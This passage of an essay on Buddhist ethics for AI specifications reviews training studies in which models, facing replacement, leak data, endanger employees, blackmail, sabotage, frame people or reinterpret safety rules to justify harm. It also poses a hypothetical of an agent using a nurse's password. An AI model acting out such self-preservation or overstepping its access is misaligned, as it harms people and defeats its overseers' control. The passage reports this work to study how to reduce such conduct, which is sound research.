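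Buddhist tradition offers a precedent for giving different groups different codes. Hanner argues that Buddhist ethics does not hold everyone to the same principles, and monks and nuns live by a much longer code than lay people do. An AI agent could likewise have a permanent code of its own, stricter than the one for nurses, without anyone regarding it as a beginner.

### Does training on principles carry over?

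A developer who has chosen a specification still has to train a system to follow it in situations that the training didn't cover. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested whether it helps to teach a model the reasons first. They trained two copies of a small model on documents that explained a preference for certain cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents explained it by the value of affordable things, and the other's by the value of American things. They then trained both copies on the same conversations, in which an assistant expressed these cheese preferences. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics. Because the conversations were identical, the difference came from the reasons given in the documents.

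The next test of the method involved a more serious problem. A model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and could prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. The specification explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and why an agent with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that the end justifies the means. It also used Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage equanimity about the agent's existence.

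Training on documents about this specification and then on example conversations reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in the model Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Training without the documents, on example conversations with written-out reasoning, reduced it only to 48% and 14%, respectively. But with many more examples, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents.

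This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use Buddhist ideas in a specification, and it has a much clearer measure of success than the GPT-4o test by Laukkonen and colleagues. But the specification also contained several other arguments, and Li and colleagues don't report results for a version without the impermanence argument, so the Buddhist part may have contributed a lot or nothing.

They also compared three ways of writing the same five rules. Models trained on the rules alone sometimes reinterpreted a safety rule to justify a harmful action. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of this misuse fell from 20% to 12% when the specification added more detailed subrules, and to 2% when it explained the values behind the rules. In Qwen3-32B, the corresponding rates were 6%, 2% and 0%. In the supplier experiment, knowing the consequences of breaking a rule made some models less reliable, so the two results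 together suggest that it matters which reasons a model learns.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about Claude. In *Teaching Claude Why*, they measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 resorted to blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime in invented scenarios. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations reduced the rate only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. They got the same improvement with a far smaller set of conversations in which the user had the ethical dilemma and the assistant gave good advice.

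Keown could welcome this result, since copying good acts had much less effect than learning why they were good. So could Siderits, who would call it evidence about how to produce useful traits. But a model can learn about a character without fully acquiring it. Kutasov and colleagues found that their models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think.

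The evidence is mixed. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose to behave well, then taught it to reason about mathematics and code. On tests of how it behaved as an agent, it did no better overall than a model trained without those documents or one trained on documents about AI systems behaving badly.

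One explanation is that OpenAI deliberately left out safety training, whereas Li and colleagues found that documents worked well only alongside examples of good conduct. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, a follow-up to their work on Gemini 3 Flash, also found that training on example chats instilled traits that carried over to unfamiliar situations. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Kutasov and colleagues got some improvement from stories about well-behaved AI systems followed only by ordinary chat training.

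None of these experiments compared readings of Buddhist ethics, but the cheese experiment shows how someone could. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same precepts and the same example conversations. One copy's documents would explain that lying is wrong because it causes suffering, and the other's that a good person is honest. Researchers could then test both copies on the 3 a.m. hospital case, where the model has the nurse's password and nobody is answering the alarm. A designer would have to choose between the two explanations if only one copy logged in, but could perhaps leave the foundation open if both kept calling.
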